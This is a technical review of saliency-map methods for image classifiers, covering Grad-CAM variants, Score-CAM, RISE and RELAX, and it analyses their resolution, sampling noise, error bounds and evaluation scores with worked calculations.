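An enlarged map easily spills over a small object. If only one cell of a 7 by 7 grid is above zero, bilinear enlargement spreads it over a square about 64 pixels wide, because the values reach zero only at the centres of the neighbouring cells. An object 20 pixels wide would fill less than a tenth of that square. Cai and Abhayaratne (2025) write in *Region-CAM* that existing methods include too much background around small objects, cover large ones incompletely, and produce edges that don't follow the object's outline. Thin objects can also disappear. When Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps to train a segmentation network, which labels every pixel, the network missed some bicycles. They suspect that the 14 by 14 grid was too coarse for the thin frames.

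In another of their failures, the segmentation marked two people's faces but not their clothes, probably because the face is the most distinctive part of a person. CAM maps also mark the head of a hen and the plates of a barbell. Wang and colleagues observed that Grad-CAM tends to mark only one of several objects of the same class. Such incomplete maps are a defect for someone who needs complete outlines, but they may correctly show what the network used, since a network can recognise a hen by its head alone.

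A gradient can also misstate how much a channel matters, because it describes the effect of a very small change, which may be quite different from the effect of removing the channel. Suppose a class score has reached a ceiling and a channel would have to lose half its activity before the score began to fall. The gradient is zero, so Grad-CAM gives the channel no weight, though removing it might lower the score a lot. Ablation-CAM would detect that drop. But if two channels carry the same evidence, removing either one alone changes the score little, so Ablation-CAM gives both low weights. *FD-CAM* (2022) switches channels on and off in groups and combines the resulting weights with gradients.

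Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with three feature maps whose Grad-CAM weights were 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021. They used each map as a mask on the image and measured how much the target score rose above that of a blank image. The map with the largest weight, which covered the head, produced the smallest rise. This is weaker evidence against gradients than it looks, because the test rescales every feature map to the range from 0 to 1. A channel's contribution to a Grad-CAM map is its weight times its activity, so a channel with a large weight and faint activity contributes little, and rescaling removes this difference. The test also measures the response to a darkened image rather than the channel's effect on the original.

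Selvaraju and colleagues found that localisation got steadily worse as they moved Grad-CAM to earlier layers of AlexNet and VGG16. Early layers respond to local patterns such as edges, which many classes share. The usual choice is therefore the last convolutional layer, which has the coarsest grid.

Transformers fit this scheme less well. A standard vision transformer might divide a 224-pixel image into 14 by 14 patches and keep one vector for each, plus a class token, an extra vector it uses to predict the class. One can arrange the patch vectors in a grid and treat each entry as a channel. But every layer mixes information between patches, so the vector at a position may not describe that part of the image. If the classifier uses only the class token, the patch vectors that leave the last layer don't affect the score, so their gradients are zero and Grad-CAM has to use an earlier point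 in the network. The scheme is easier to apply to transformers that keep a spatial grid throughout, as convolutional networks do.

### Getting finer maps

LayerCAM (2021) makes earlier layers usable by giving each position its own weight. It multiplies every value in a feature map by the gradient at the same position, with negative gradients set to zero, and adds up the channels. In the 2 by 2 example, the top row becomes 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so the dog's cell has four times the value of its neighbor, compared with 2.5 times under Grad-CAM. LayerCAM then combines the maps of several layers, using the deep ones for rough location and the early ones for detail.

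Cai and Abhayaratne's own method, Region-CAM, separates the gradients from the feature maps:

1. At each of several layers, it adds up the positive gradients over all channels, which gives one map per layer, and then adds these maps together.
2. It groups the positions in a layer into ten clusters with similar features. In early layers, the cluster borders follow visible edges in the image.
3. It replaces each value in the combined map with the average over its cluster, and repeats this from deep layers to early ones.

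The test used a threshold to turn the maps into object outlines, then scored them by mean intersection over union. This is the area where the predicted and annotated regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover together, averaged over classes. All methods used the same 38-layer ResNet.

| Method | PASCAL VOC, best threshold | PASCAL VOC, average over thresholds | COCO, best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
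| CAM | 46.51% | 26.78% | 20.15% |
| Grad-CAM | 44.83% | 25.64% | 26.17% |
| LayerCAM | 54.02% | 26.59% | 31.43% |
| Region-CAM | 60.12% | 38.39% | 36.38% |

LayerCAM gains 7.5 points over CAM on PASCAL VOC at the best threshold, but nothing on average. Its maps are patchy, with a few high points inside each object and weak values elsewhere, so the outline depends heavily on the threshold. Region-CAM does better on both measures. Its combined gradients alone scored 54.09% on PASCAL VOC, and averaging within clusters added the remaining six points.

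That last step may make the map less faithful to the network, because the cluster borders come from the image's features and are the same for every class. If a network recognises a dog by its muzzle and the whole dog falls into one cluster, Region-CAM spreads the muzzle's importance over the dog. The map then outlines the dog better but no longer shows which part the network used.

Cai and Abhayaratne also blacked out the pixels where each map exceeded 85% of its maximum, then classified the images again. VGG16's accuracy fell from 70.02% to 57.16% with Region-CAM, 62.53% with Grad-CAM and 68.45% with LayerCAM. They take this as evidence that Region-CAM finds the most important regions. However, Region-CAM's averaging creates large plateaus and LayerCAM has only a few high points, so the same threshold hides different amounts of the image. Part of the gap probably reflects that difference.

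CAMERAS uses the last layer but enlarges the image. It feeds the network copies of the image at several sizes, up to about 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, and skips any size at which the predicted class changes. At the largest size, ResNet50's last grid is about 32 by 32. CAMERAS resizes the feature maps and gradients from each copy to the original image size and averages each over the copies. It then multiplies the averaged maps by the averaged gradients at each position and adds up the channels.

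In the pointing game with ResNet50, Jalwana and colleagues report that their method scored 94.2% on PASCAL VOC, against 90.4% for Grad-CAM, and 69.9% against 57.3% on COCO, which has many more small objects. With VGG16, it scored slightly below Grad-CAM on PASCAL VOC (86.2% against 86.6%) and slightly above it on COCO (55.4% against 54.2%). They attribute the difference between the networks to ResNet being the better classifier. Another possible reason is that VGG16's last convolutional layer already has a 14 by 14 grid, so there was less resolution to gain. The pointing game tests only where the map peaks, so these results can't confirm that the finer detail elsewhere in the map is correct.

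### Feature maps as masks

Some methods combine the two families by hiding parts of the image with masks made from feature maps. Score-CAM works as follows:

1. Run the image through the network once and keep the feature maps of the chosen layer.
2. Enlarge each feature map to image size and rescale its values to the range from 0 to 1.
3. Multiply the image by each of these masks, run the model on the result, and subtract the class score of a blank baseline image.
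4. Turn the resulting scores $S_k$ into weights $\alpha_k = e^{S_k}/\sum_j e^{S_j}$, which are all positive and add up to one.
5. Add up the weighted feature maps and apply ReLU.

Step 3 takes one forward pass per channel. VGG16 has 512 channels in its last convolutional layer and ResNet50 has 2,048, so Score-CAM needs about an eighth as many passes as Petsiuk and colleagues used for RISE on VGG16, and about a quarter as many on ResNet50. Score-CAM is still far slower than Grad-CAM. Dekdegue and colleagues measured about 4 seconds per ImageNet image for Score-CAM and 0.03 seconds for Grad-CAM.

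Step 4 never produces a negative weight, so a channel that lowers the class score still adds to the map. The published algorithm uses raw class scores, which can differ widely. If a programmer uses probabilities instead, the $S_k$ differ by at most 1, so no weight can be more than $e \approx 2.7$ times another, and the map comes close to a plain average of the feature maps.

In Wang and colleagues' Average Drop test, which keeps only the highlighted half of each image, the drop in VGG16's confidence was 31.5% for Score-CAM, 47.8% for Grad-CAM and 47.0% for RISE. This clearly favours Score-CAM, but the test closely resembles the way Score-CAM weights its channels.

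Many of Score-CAM's masks seem redundant. Group-CAM (2021) merges similar feature maps before masking. In tests by Dekdegue and colleagues, Group-CAM took about 0.5 seconds per ImageNet image and had an average drop of 19.29%, slightly better than Score-CAM's 20.13%.

Their own method, Fusion-CAM, merges a Grad-CAM map with a Score-CAM map. It sets the lowest 10% of the Grad-CAM map to zero, weights each map by the class score of the image masked with it, and adds the two. It then compares the sum with the Score-CAM map pixel by pixel. If the two values are $L_1$ and $L_2$ and their similarity is $s = 1 - |L_1 - L_2|$, the result is

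$$s\,\max(L_1, L_2) + (1-s)\,\frac{L_1+L_2}{2}.$$

Values of 0.8 and 0.6 give 0.78, close to the larger one, and values of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.58, close to their average.

On ImageNet with ResNet50, Fusion-CAM reduced the average drop to 13.25%, compared with 26.32% for Grad-CAM. Simply adding the Grad-CAM and Score-CAM maps gave 17.96%. This version of the test multiplies the whole image by the map, so a map equal to 1 everywhere would leave the image unchanged and get a perfect score of zero. This gives broad maps an advantage, and Fusion-CAM's formula favours the larger value. The other scores are less one-sided, with Fusion-CAM better than Grad-CAM on insertion (67.12 against 61.19, higher is better) but slightly worse on deletion (19.26 against 18.23, lower is better).

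SISE stays closer to RISE. In *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks through Attribution-Based Input Sampling and Block-Wise Feature Aggregation*, Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and colleagues keep RISE's averaging but replace its random masks with masks made from feature maps. They take the feature maps from the end of each of the network's main blocks, discard those whose average gradient for the class isn't positive, and enlarge the rest into masks. For each block, they average the masks, weighting each by the class score and dividing it by its total, because a mask that shows most of the image would otherwise add a high score to the background. Finally, they merge the block maps from early to deep, each time removing whatever lies outside the active region of the deeper map.

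For ResNet50, SISE starts with 3,904 feature maps and keeps about 1,900. It took 9.21 seconds per image, compared with 26.08 for RISE and 0.019 for Grad-CAM. Discarding every channel whose gradient was below half the maximum reduced the time to 0.65 seconds with only a slight loss of quality. Sattarzadeh and colleagues also kept only the top 15% of pixels in each PASCAL VOC image and measured the average drop in the model's confidence, where lower is better. With ResNet50, the drop was 30.92% for SISE, 35.80% for Grad-CAM and 39.77% for RISE. With VGG16, SISE was only slightly better than RISE, at 38.40% against 39.62%.

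SISE works only on convolutional networks, but ViT-CX (2022) applies a similar idea to vision transformers. It arranges the patch vectors of a late layer in a grid, turns the values of each vector dimension across the grid into a mask, and merges similar masks. It then runs the model on each masked image to measure the class score, so it doesn't need a meaningful gradient at that layer.

Masks taken from feature maps follow the contents of the image. A single mask can show a whole dog and little else, which a random 7 by 7 grid rarely does. These methods also have no sampling noise, but unlike RISE, they cannot explain a model from its output alone.

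If a model gave the same score to every masked image, RISE with many masks would produce a flat map, correctly showing that no region mattered, but Score-CAM would produce the average of the feature maps it uses as masks, which could still look like the object. Wang and colleagues report that Score-CAM passes a standard sanity check, in which randomising the network's weights has to change the map. But random weights also change the feature maps, so passing the check doesn't show whether the shape in a Score-CAM map comes from the scores or from the masks.

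## Where the noise in randomly masked maps comes from

RISE and RELAX average over a random sample of masks, so two runs on the same photograph give slightly different maps. Petsiuk and colleagues write that this sampling sometimes makes RISE maps noisy, especially when an image contains objects of varying sizes. They attribute only part of the background noise in their failure cases to sampling, and they do not explain the rest or why object size should matter.

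### The error at a background pixel

Neither the RISE paper nor the RELAX paper gives a formula for the typical error, but deriving one takes only a few lines. Take a background pixel whose visibility has no effect on the score. Let $f$ be the score of a randomly masked image and $M$ the mask value at that pixel, either 0 or 1. Each mask contributes $fM/p$ to the RISE average. Since $M$ is independent of $f$ and $M^2 = M$,

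$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{fM}{p}\right] = \mathbb{E}[f], \qquad \mathrm{Var}\left[\frac{fM}{p}\right] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f^2]}{p} - (\mathbb{E}[f])^2.$$

The masks are independent of one another, so averaging over $N$ of them divides the variance by $N$:

$$\mathrm{Var}\big[\hat S(\lambda)\big] = \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}[f^2]}{p} - (\mathbb{E}[f])^2\right).$$

In the toy example with one object in one cell, the score is 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability and $p$ is 0.5. Then $\mathbb{E}[f] = 0.5$ and $\mathbb{E}[f^2] = 0.41$, so 4,000 masks give a variance of (0.82 − 0.25)/4,000, or about 0.00014. Its square root, 0.012, is the standard error, the typical distance between one run's value and the value that unlimited masks would give. The contrast is 0.4, more than 30 times as large, so the object stands out.

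The error shrinks with the square root of the number of masks, so halving the error takes four times as many masks. In this example, 100 masks would be enough to find the object, with an error of 0.075, and 16,000 masks reduce the error to 0.006.

The formula also suggests why varying object sizes are a problem for these maps. The background error depends on the scores of the masked images, so it is about the same across the whole map, but the contrast differs for each object. If a large object raises the score by 0.8 and a small one beside it raises it by 0.02, their contrasts are 0.4 and 0.01. With an error of 0.012, the large object is obvious and the small one looks like background noise.

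### Why the noise comes in patches

All pixels in one mask cell are visible or hidden together, so they share the same error. If the grid never moved and had hard borders, the noise would look like a chessboard with random shades.

The random shifts and gradual borders smooth out the chessboard pattern, but the patches remain. For cells 37 pixels wide, the correlation between the errors at two background pixels falls to about one half at a distance of 26 pixels, one quarter at 37 and zero at about 73. A speckle is therefore roughly as large as a mask cell. Slightly blurring the finished map does little to remove it, because the noise is already smooth at the scale of the blur. A single speckle can also look like the trace of a small object.

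Noise is visible even in easy cases. Part of the 0.012 error in the toy example shifts the whole map up or down, which nobody would notice. The remaining 0.010 varies from cell to cell. Among 48 background cells, the highest and lowest values would typically differ by about 0.045, or a tenth of the colour scale if it runs from the map's minimum to its maximum. If the contrast were ten times smaller, the background noise would span more than half of the scale.

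These figures assume that each pixel is either fully visible or fully hidden. In real masks, many pixels are partly visible, so the mask values vary less. This reduces the noise, but it also reduces the contrast, because an object is less often completely shown or completely hidden.

### Dividing by the actual mask sum

One can split the variance formula into two terms:

$$\mathrm{Var}\big[\hat S(\lambda)\big] = \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{\mathrm{Var}[f]}{p} + \frac{1-p}{p}\,(\mathbb{E}[f])^2\right).$$

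The term with $\mathrm{Var}[f]$ arises because the score depends on which other pixels are visible. The other term arises because chance makes some pixels visible more often than others. With 4,000 masks, a pixel might easily be visible 2,032 times instead of the expected 2,000. The published RISE formula divides by the expected number, $pN$, so the pixel's value comes out 1.6% too high on average. This noise is proportional to the average score, so it is present even when the score hardly varies.

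Dividing by the sum of the mask values at the pixel removes nearly all of this counting noise. In the toy example, the error falls only from 0.012 to 0.009, because the score varies a lot. The difference is much larger in RELAX, where the similarity usually stays high. Suppose the mean similarity is 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and showing a particular object raises it by 0.02. With $p = 0.5$ and 3,000 masks, the two ways of dividing give these results:

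| | Divide by $pN$ | Divide by the mask sum |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Standard error | 0.0147 | 0.0013 |
| Contrast in standard errors | about 0.7 | about 8 |

The object is lost in the noise with the first divisor, $pN$, but easy to see with the second, though both maps come from the same model runs. Dividing by $pN$ would require about 387,000 masks to show the object as clearly. Equation 2 of the RELAX paper halves both the contrast and the error, so their ratio stays at 0.7.

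These numbers are invented, but cosine similarities between versions of the same image should have a high average and a small spread. Wickstrøm and colleagues used the one-pass algorithm, which divides by the mask sum and so avoids most of the counting noise that a direct implementation of equation 2 produces.

Another remedy, with almost the same effect, is to subtract the average score from every score before multiplying by the masks. Subtracting it from the finished map, as the correction by Hatakeyama and colleagues does in effect, doesn't remove the counting noise, because the noise is already in the map by then.

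### What the RELAX error bound guarantees

Wickstrøm and colleagues chose their number of masks with the help of a theorem. If the similarity lies between 0 and 1, the error at a pixel is at least $t$ with probability no more than $\delta$, provided that

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t^2}.$$

The proof uses McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far a function of independent random variables is likely to differ from its mean if no single variable can change it much. Here, one mask can change the average by at most $1/N$.

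The preprint claims that 3,000 masks ensure an error below 0.01 with a probability of 0.99, but the theorem doesn't support this. With $t = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.01$, it requires $5.298/0.0002$, or about 26,500 masks. With 3,000 masks and the same confidence, it guarantees only that the error is below about 0.03. For an error of 0.01 with 3,000 masks, the inequality gives an upper bound of 1.1 on the failure probability, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

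The guarantee also covers only one pixel at a time. Dividing $\delta$ equally among all 50,176 pixels extends it to the whole map, but an error of 0.01 then requires about 80,600 masks.

An error of 0.03 would be serious in a map whose contrast is 0.01, but Wickstrøm and colleagues found that the actual error was far below the bound. They measured it on ten photographs from PASCAL VOC, taking the average of ten runs with 10,000 masks each as the true value. A likely reason for the gap is that the bound has to hold for every possible distribution of scores, including ones much more variable than real similarities. Wickstrøm and colleagues attribute the gap to the similarity almost never reaching 0, since no mask removes everything. This can't be the main reason, because the theorem concerns the product of similarity and mask value, which is 0 whenever the pixel is hidden.

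Under the assumptions in the table above, the one-pass version has a standard error of 0.0013, so errors of 0.01 would practically never occur. The preprint's claim may well be true of the published maps, even though the theorem doesn't prove it.

Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues (2024), in *REPEAT*, tried to tighten the bound. They replaced the range from 0 to 1 with the range of similarities they observed, from a minimum $a$ to a maximum $b$:

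$$N \ge (b-a)\,\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t^2}.$$

On 1,000 photographs with 1,000 masks each, the similarity ranged from 0.5 to 0.84. They report that 1,258 masks are enough for an error of 0.035 with 95% confidence, which they describe as similar to the earlier work.

The formula gives about 512 masks with these values, but it contains two mistakes that partly cancel. The range should start at 0, because the product of similarity and mask is 0 for a hidden pixel. The range should also be squared, as McDiarmid's inequality requires. Correcting both mistakes gives about 1,060 masks, so the reported 1,258 is more than enough. That number happens to be close to what the printed formula gives for a range from 0 to 0.84.

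### How many masks a map needs

The number of masks needed depends on the grid and the picture. Sakowicz (2022) tested RISE and a variant with irregular mask cells in a master's thesis, *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, and found that about 300 masks are usually enough for a coarse grid. Grids with fewer than 6 cells per side converged quickly but gave imprecise maps. Grids finer than 12 by 12 gave noisy maps unless there were more than 10,000 masks.

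The toy example shows why finer grids are noisier. On a 14 by 14 grid, the object covers four cells instead of one. If each cell contributes a quarter of the effect on the score, the contrast per cell falls from 0.4 to 0.1. The error with 4,000 masks falls only from 0.012 to 0.009, so it takes about nine times as many masks to get the same ratio of contrast to noise. In real classifiers, the contributions don't add up so neatly, but finer grids are still noisier.

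Independent maps still differ when each uses a very large number of masks. Sakowicz generated seven maps with 50,000 masks each for several grids and keep probabilities. SSIM, a measure that compares local brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical images, was above 0.99 throughout. Agreement was lower on a stricter measure based on edge directions. At keep probabilities of 0.05, 0.30 and 0.60, it was 0.88, 0.89 and 0.92 on a 7 by 7 grid, and 0.94, 0.96 and 0.97 on a 3 by 3 grid. The lower figures probably reflect faint speckle in flat areas, where a tiny difference in value can reverse the direction of an edge.

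Rounding adds almost no noise to the maps. Sakowicz computed maps from the same 3,000 masks with 16-bit and with 32-bit numbers, and the SSIM between the two versions was 99.999%. Using 16-bit numbers can also nearly halve the computing time.

Brunke, Agrawal and George report worse convergence in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021). They ran RISE three times on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using the standard 7 by 7 grid but 32,768 masks, about four times as many as Petsiuk and colleagues used for the same network. They counted the maps as converged for only 389 of the photographs.

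A different cut-off for convergence could have changed that count considerably. Two maps counted as converged if the square root of their summed squared pixel differences was below 2,000. Brunke and colleagues chose this value because it was the peak of the distribution over the 1,000 photographs, and they found by inspection that it gave good results.

The distance can't exceed about 224 for maps with values between 0 and 1, so each map was presumably stretched to a scale of 0 to 255 first. On that scale, a distance of 2,000 corresponds to a typical difference of 9 levels per pixel, or 3.5% of the range. Stretching amplifies the noise in maps with little contrast. The 611 failures therefore mean that the noise was noticeable relative to the signal in those maps, not that the errors were large in absolute terms.

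One of the failures was the map for a photograph of many goldfish. It didn't converge at $p = 0.5$ but did at $p = 0.1$, though only when the number of masks approached 32,768. Brunke and colleagues suggest that at least one goldfish is almost always visible when half the image is unmasked, so the score is always high and no single fish seems to matter.

A small calculation supports this. Suppose there are eight fish in eight separate cells, and the score is 0.9 if at least one is visible and 0.1 otherwise. These are the results for RISE with 8,000 masks:

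| Keep probability | Contrast of one fish | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.344 | 0.023 | 15 |

Lowering the keep probability to 0.1 more than doubles the error but increases the contrast about a hundredfold. Still, 0.1 is not necessarily a better default, because a classifier that relies on several parts of one large object may fail to recognise it when nine tenths of the image is hidden.

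Changing the grid had no consistent effect on convergence. As the grid became finer, from 3 by 3 to 7 by 7, the average distance between runs rose for a photograph of a Yorkshire terrier and fell for one of a pug. Brunke and colleagues found no sign that the best grid was related to the object's size.

Using 32,768 masks, about four times the usual number for ResNet50, only halves the error. When the contrast is a small fraction of the error, as with the eight fish at $p = 0.5$, changing the keep probability helps much more than adding masks.

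### Choosing the masks more carefully

A grid of all zeros or all ones tells the user nothing about where the important features are. Sakowicz calculates the probability of getting one on an $s$ by $s$ grid as

$$P_U = p^{s^2} + (1-p)^{s^2}.$$

On a 3 by 3 grid with $p = 0.1$, almost 39% of the masks are useless in this way. Sakowicz replaces them with new grids that have at least one visible and one hidden cell. To test this, he generated sets of seven maps with and without replacement and compared them to reference maps made from 50,000 masks. Replacement brought the maps closer to the references early in the process and made them more similar to each other, but the advantage faded as the number of masks grew.

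The remedy makes no difference at RISE's default settings, because a 7 by 7 grid with $p = 0.5$ comes out uniform only about once in 280 trillion draws. Even at $p = 0.1$, the probability of a uniform grid is only 0.6%.

Spreading the masks more evenly has wider use. A simple way is to pair every mask with its opposite, which shows what the first one hides. Each pixel is then visible in exactly half the masks, so there is no counting noise. In the toy example, this gives an error of 0.009, the same as dividing by the mask sum, so combining the two gains nothing for a background pixel. Pairing works only at $p = 0.5$, because the opposite of a mask that shows a tenth of the image shows nine tenths of it.

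Quasi-random sampling extends the idea to combinations of cells. A Sobol sequence, for instance, is a fixed list of points that fills a space more evenly than random draws, which tend to leave gaps and clusters. Each point has one number per mask cell, and rounding these to 0 or 1 gives a grid.

For smooth functions of a few variables, the error of a Sobol sample shrinks almost in proportion to $1/N$ instead of $1/\sqrt{N}$. At that rate, four times as many masks would cut the error to nearly a quarter instead of a half. But a 7 by 7 grid has 49 variables, and rounding them to 0 or 1 destroys the smoothness, so this rate isn't guaranteed for saliency maps. Experiments on the model in question are needed to measure how much a Sobol sequence reduces the error at a few thousand masks.

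### Filtering uncertain pixels and repeating the whole map

U-RELAX sets a pixel to zero if its uncertainty is too high. This uncertainty is different from sampling noise, because a pixel can have high uncertainty even when its importance is estimated precisely.

The results with U-RELAX are mixed. Wickstrøm and colleagues tested it on a network trained with labels and on two trained without them, SimCLR and SwAV. Monotonicity, their faithfulness score, rose from 18.3 to 23.6 for the labelled network and from 20.2 to 22.9 for SimCLR, but fell from 21.3 to 18.3 for SwAV. Relevance rank accuracy fell in every case, for example from 56.4% to 52.4% for the labelled network on PASCAL VOC. Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest that the filter removes uncertain pixels near the borders of large objects.

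REPEAT starts from a different question, which is whether a pixel is reliably important. Suppose the threshold for importance is 2, and two pixels have values of 5.6 ± 0.1 and 5.6 ± 1.2. RELAX would call the second pixel more uncertain, but both are clearly above the threshold. REPEAT works as follows:

1. Make ten RELAX maps of the same image, each with about 1,000 new masks.
2. In each map, count a pixel as important if its value is at least the average of that map.
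3. Give the pixel a score of 0 for every map in which it is unimportant. For the others, give it its value divided by the map's maximum.
4. Take the average of the ten scores, $\bar p$, as the importance and $\bar p(1-\bar p)$ as the uncertainty.

A pixel that is above average in all ten maps, at 95% of the maximum each time, gets an importance of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05. A pixel that is above average in only five maps, at 93% of the maximum, gets an importance of 0.465 and an uncertainty of 0.25, which is about as high as the formula allows.

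The weights in step 3 can distort this. A pixel marked as important in all ten maps, but only at half the maximum, also gets an uncertainty of 0.25. This should be rare with RELAX, because its background values are usually close to the maximum, but it could happen with other methods of making the maps.

REPEAT relies on sampling noise. Wickstrøm and colleagues accept a larger error in each map, 0.04 instead of 0.035, so that the ten maps differ more. With unlimited masks, all ten would be identical, and no pixel would be classed as important in some maps and unimportant in others. REPEAT's uncertainty therefore depends on the number of masks per map, whereas RELAX's does not.

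REPEAT's importance maps locate objects no better than RELAX's. Both methods scored 0.71 for localisation on COCO with ResNet50. REPEAT's map was also less stable, with a robustness score of 0.22 against RELAX's 0.01, where lower is better. A hard threshold makes this instability likely, because a small change in a pixel's value can move it across the threshold. On another network, making 30 maps instead of 10 reduced the robustness score from 0.21 to 0.12 and left localisation unchanged.

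The uncertainty maps improved more. Wickstrøm and colleagues tested whether uncertainty was higher on satellite images, which the networks had not been trained on, than on ordinary photographs. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0 means perfect separation in the wrong direction. With ResNet50, REPEAT scored 1.000 and RELAX 0.000, so RELAX's uncertainty was consistently lower on the unfamiliar images. But REPEAT isn't reliable on all unfamiliar images. On small pictures of clothing, it scored at least 0.999 with ResNet50 but only 0.001 with a vision transformer. Wickstrøm and colleagues suspect the score was low because the plain black backgrounds were marked as unimportant with high certainty.

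Ten maps with 1,000 masks each take about 10,000 model runs, more than three times as many as one standard RELAX map. A user who only wants less noise could use the same number of runs for a single RELAX map, which would reduce its sampling error by a factor of about 1.8. Unlike a single map, REPEAT indicates which pixels would switch between important and unimportant in a new run.

### Errors that more masks do not remove

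A map that comes out the same in every run can still be wrong about the original photograph. If the model reacts to the fill colour or to shapes that the masks create, this reaction becomes part of the expected score. Using more masks makes the estimate of that score more precise but does not remove the reaction.

Brunke and colleagues separated the two kinds of error by varying what replaced the hidden pixels. They compared black, grey, white, a heavily blurred copy of the image and RISE's usual fill. RISE multiplies the mask with the image after preprocessing, which for their network means after subtracting an average colour, so hidden pixels take on that average colour rather than black.

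This comparison used 16,384 masks and only photographs whose maps had converged, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain large differences. The maps still changed with the fill. In one photograph, the map highlighted more people with one fill than with another. In a photograph of a bird, the highlighted part moved from the left wing to the feet.

They present four such photographs, which show that the fill can matter a great deal, but they don't report how often changes of this size occur. Wickstrøm and colleagues found only small changes in RELAX's localisation scores when they filled with noise instead of zeros. The two results are compatible, because an average over 1,000 images can stay almost the same while individual maps change.

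Besides the fill, masked images are unusual because masks on a fine grid rarely show a large object whole. If an object covers 16 cells and the keep probability $p$ is 0.5, only about one mask in 65,536 shows all of it. A classifier that needs the whole outline will almost never recognise the object. A coarser grid or a higher keep probability would help, but a few thousand more masks of the same kind wouldn't.

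Brunke and colleagues conclude that current methods of this type are too unreliable for practical use. That seems too strong for sampling noise, which a user can measure by running the method again with new masks. To test the effect of the fill separately, the user can change only the fill and keep the same masks, which keeps most of the sampling noise from obscuring the comparison. If the map changes substantially, however, the test doesn't show which fill gives the right map, because holes in a photograph have no natural colour.

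## Sparseness and focus, and what their scores depend on

Background pixels in a RISE map have values around the average score of the masked images, while those in a Grad-CAM map can be exactly zero. Most sparseness and focus scores treat any value above zero as importance, so the two methods can score very differently even when their maps rank the pixels in the same order.

### The same map with two zero levels

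In the toy map, one of 49 cells has the value 0.9 and the other 48 have 0.5. The Gini index is easiest to work out here in another form, as the average difference between two pixels divided by twice the average value:

$$G = \frac{\sum_i\sum_j |v_i - v_j|}{2d\sum_i v_i}.$$

The two values in a pair differ only if the pair includes the object's cell. There are 96 such pairs, counting each order separately, and each differs by 0.4, so the numerator is 38.4. The values sum to 24.9, so the denominator is 2 × 49 × 24.9 = 2,440 and the Gini index is 0.016. Subtracting the minimum, 0.5, from every cell doesn't change the differences but reduces the sum to 0.4, so the denominator becomes 39.2 and the Gini index 0.98. By this measure, the map has gone from almost perfectly flat to almost perfectly sparse, although the order of the pixels hasn't changed.

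Adding a constant $c$ to a non-negative map with mean $\mu$ multiplies its Gini index by $\mu/(\mu+c)$. The map also scores as less sparse on entropy, which is 3.887 for the original toy map, just below the maximum of 3.892 for 49 cells, and 0 after the subtraction. *BEExAI* (2024), a benchmark that includes both scores, describes the ideal for entropy as a few features with high contributions and the others near 0. An unadjusted RISE map can't come close to that unless the average score is near zero.

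The energy-based pointing game, which measures focus, has the same problem. The object's cell holds 0.9 of 24.9, or 3.6%, before the subtraction and 100% after it. If a map has focus $F$ and the box covers a fraction $q$ of the image, adding $c$ changes the focus to

$$\frac{\mu F + cq}{\mu + c}.$$

A map's focus score is a weighted average of the focus it would have without its background and the score of a completely flat map. When the background is high, the score mostly reflects the size of the bounding box.

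The zero level doesn't affect scores that use only the order of the pixels, which are deletion, insertion, the pointing game, top-k intersection and relevance rank accuracy.

### What noise does once the minimum is gone

Subtracting the minimum works this well only on a map without noise. With 4,000 masks, the background cells of the toy map vary with a standard deviation of about 0.010. The lowest of the 48 is typically 0.022 below their average, so after the subtraction the average background cell still has a value of 0.022. The background cells add up to about 1.07, compared with 0.42 for the object. Focus therefore drops to 28%, even though the object is 40 standard deviations above the background average.

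A gentler option is to subtract the average score of all masked images and then set negative values to zero, as Grad-CAM does. About half the background cells become zero, and the rest keep only small values.

| Zero level | Gini, no noise | Focus, no noise | Gini, 4,000 masks | Focus, 4,000 masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.016 | 3.6% | 0.026 | 3.6% |
| Minimum subtracted | 0.98 | 100% | 0.44 | 28% |
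| Average score subtracted, negatives set to zero | 0.98 | 100% | 0.88 | 68% |

Adding masks improves sparseness and focus slowly. With 16,000 masks, the map with its minimum subtracted reaches a Gini index of 0.55 and a focus of 43%. The choice of which value to treat as zero therefore matters more here than a fourfold increase in computation. However, setting negative values to zero also erases regions that lower the model's score when they are visible.

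### The energy-based results in the Score-CAM paper

Wang and colleagues used the energy-based pointing game to compare eight methods on VGG16, with 500 ImageNet photographs that each had a single box for the target class. RISE scored lowest, at 36.3%. Grad-CAM scored 48.1%, its variant Grad-CAM++ 49.3%, and Score-CAM 63.7%. A plain gradient map, which usually looks like scattered dots, scored 41.3%.

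They don't state how they normalised the finished maps before summing the values. If they scored the RISE maps unchanged, the background could account for much of the deficit.

A rough calculation shows how much. In the two RISE maps for which Hatakeyama and colleagues give a range, the lowest value is about 70% of the highest. Suppose the average pixel is at 80%. Subtracting the minimum then removes seven eighths of the map's total, so the focus of the unchanged map is one eighth of its focus after subtraction plus seven eighths of the box's share of the image. Wang and colleagues don't report the average size of the boxes, so two possible values have to do:

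| Average box | Focus of the unchanged map | Focus after subtracting the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of the image | 36.3% | 80% |
| 35% of the image | 36.3% | 45% |

In the first case RISE would score higher than Score-CAM, and in the second it would still score lower than Grad-CAM. If Wang and colleagues had already subtracted the minimum, the zero level would explain none of the gap, and RISE's low score would come from noise or from importance that really lies outside the box. We can't tell from the published figure which method concentrates more of its map on the object.

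Score-CAM's large lead over Grad-CAM hasn't held up well either. *Shap-CAM* (2022) repeated the test with VGG16 on 2,000 random ImageNet photographs and got 39.95% for Grad-CAM and 40.10% for Score-CAM. Its own method scored 40.45%. The paper takes this as confirmation that its maps contain less noise, but a lead of 0.35 percentage points over Score-CAM is weak evidence for that. *SS-CAM* (2020) also used 2,000 random photographs and found small margins, with its method ahead on two of three networks.

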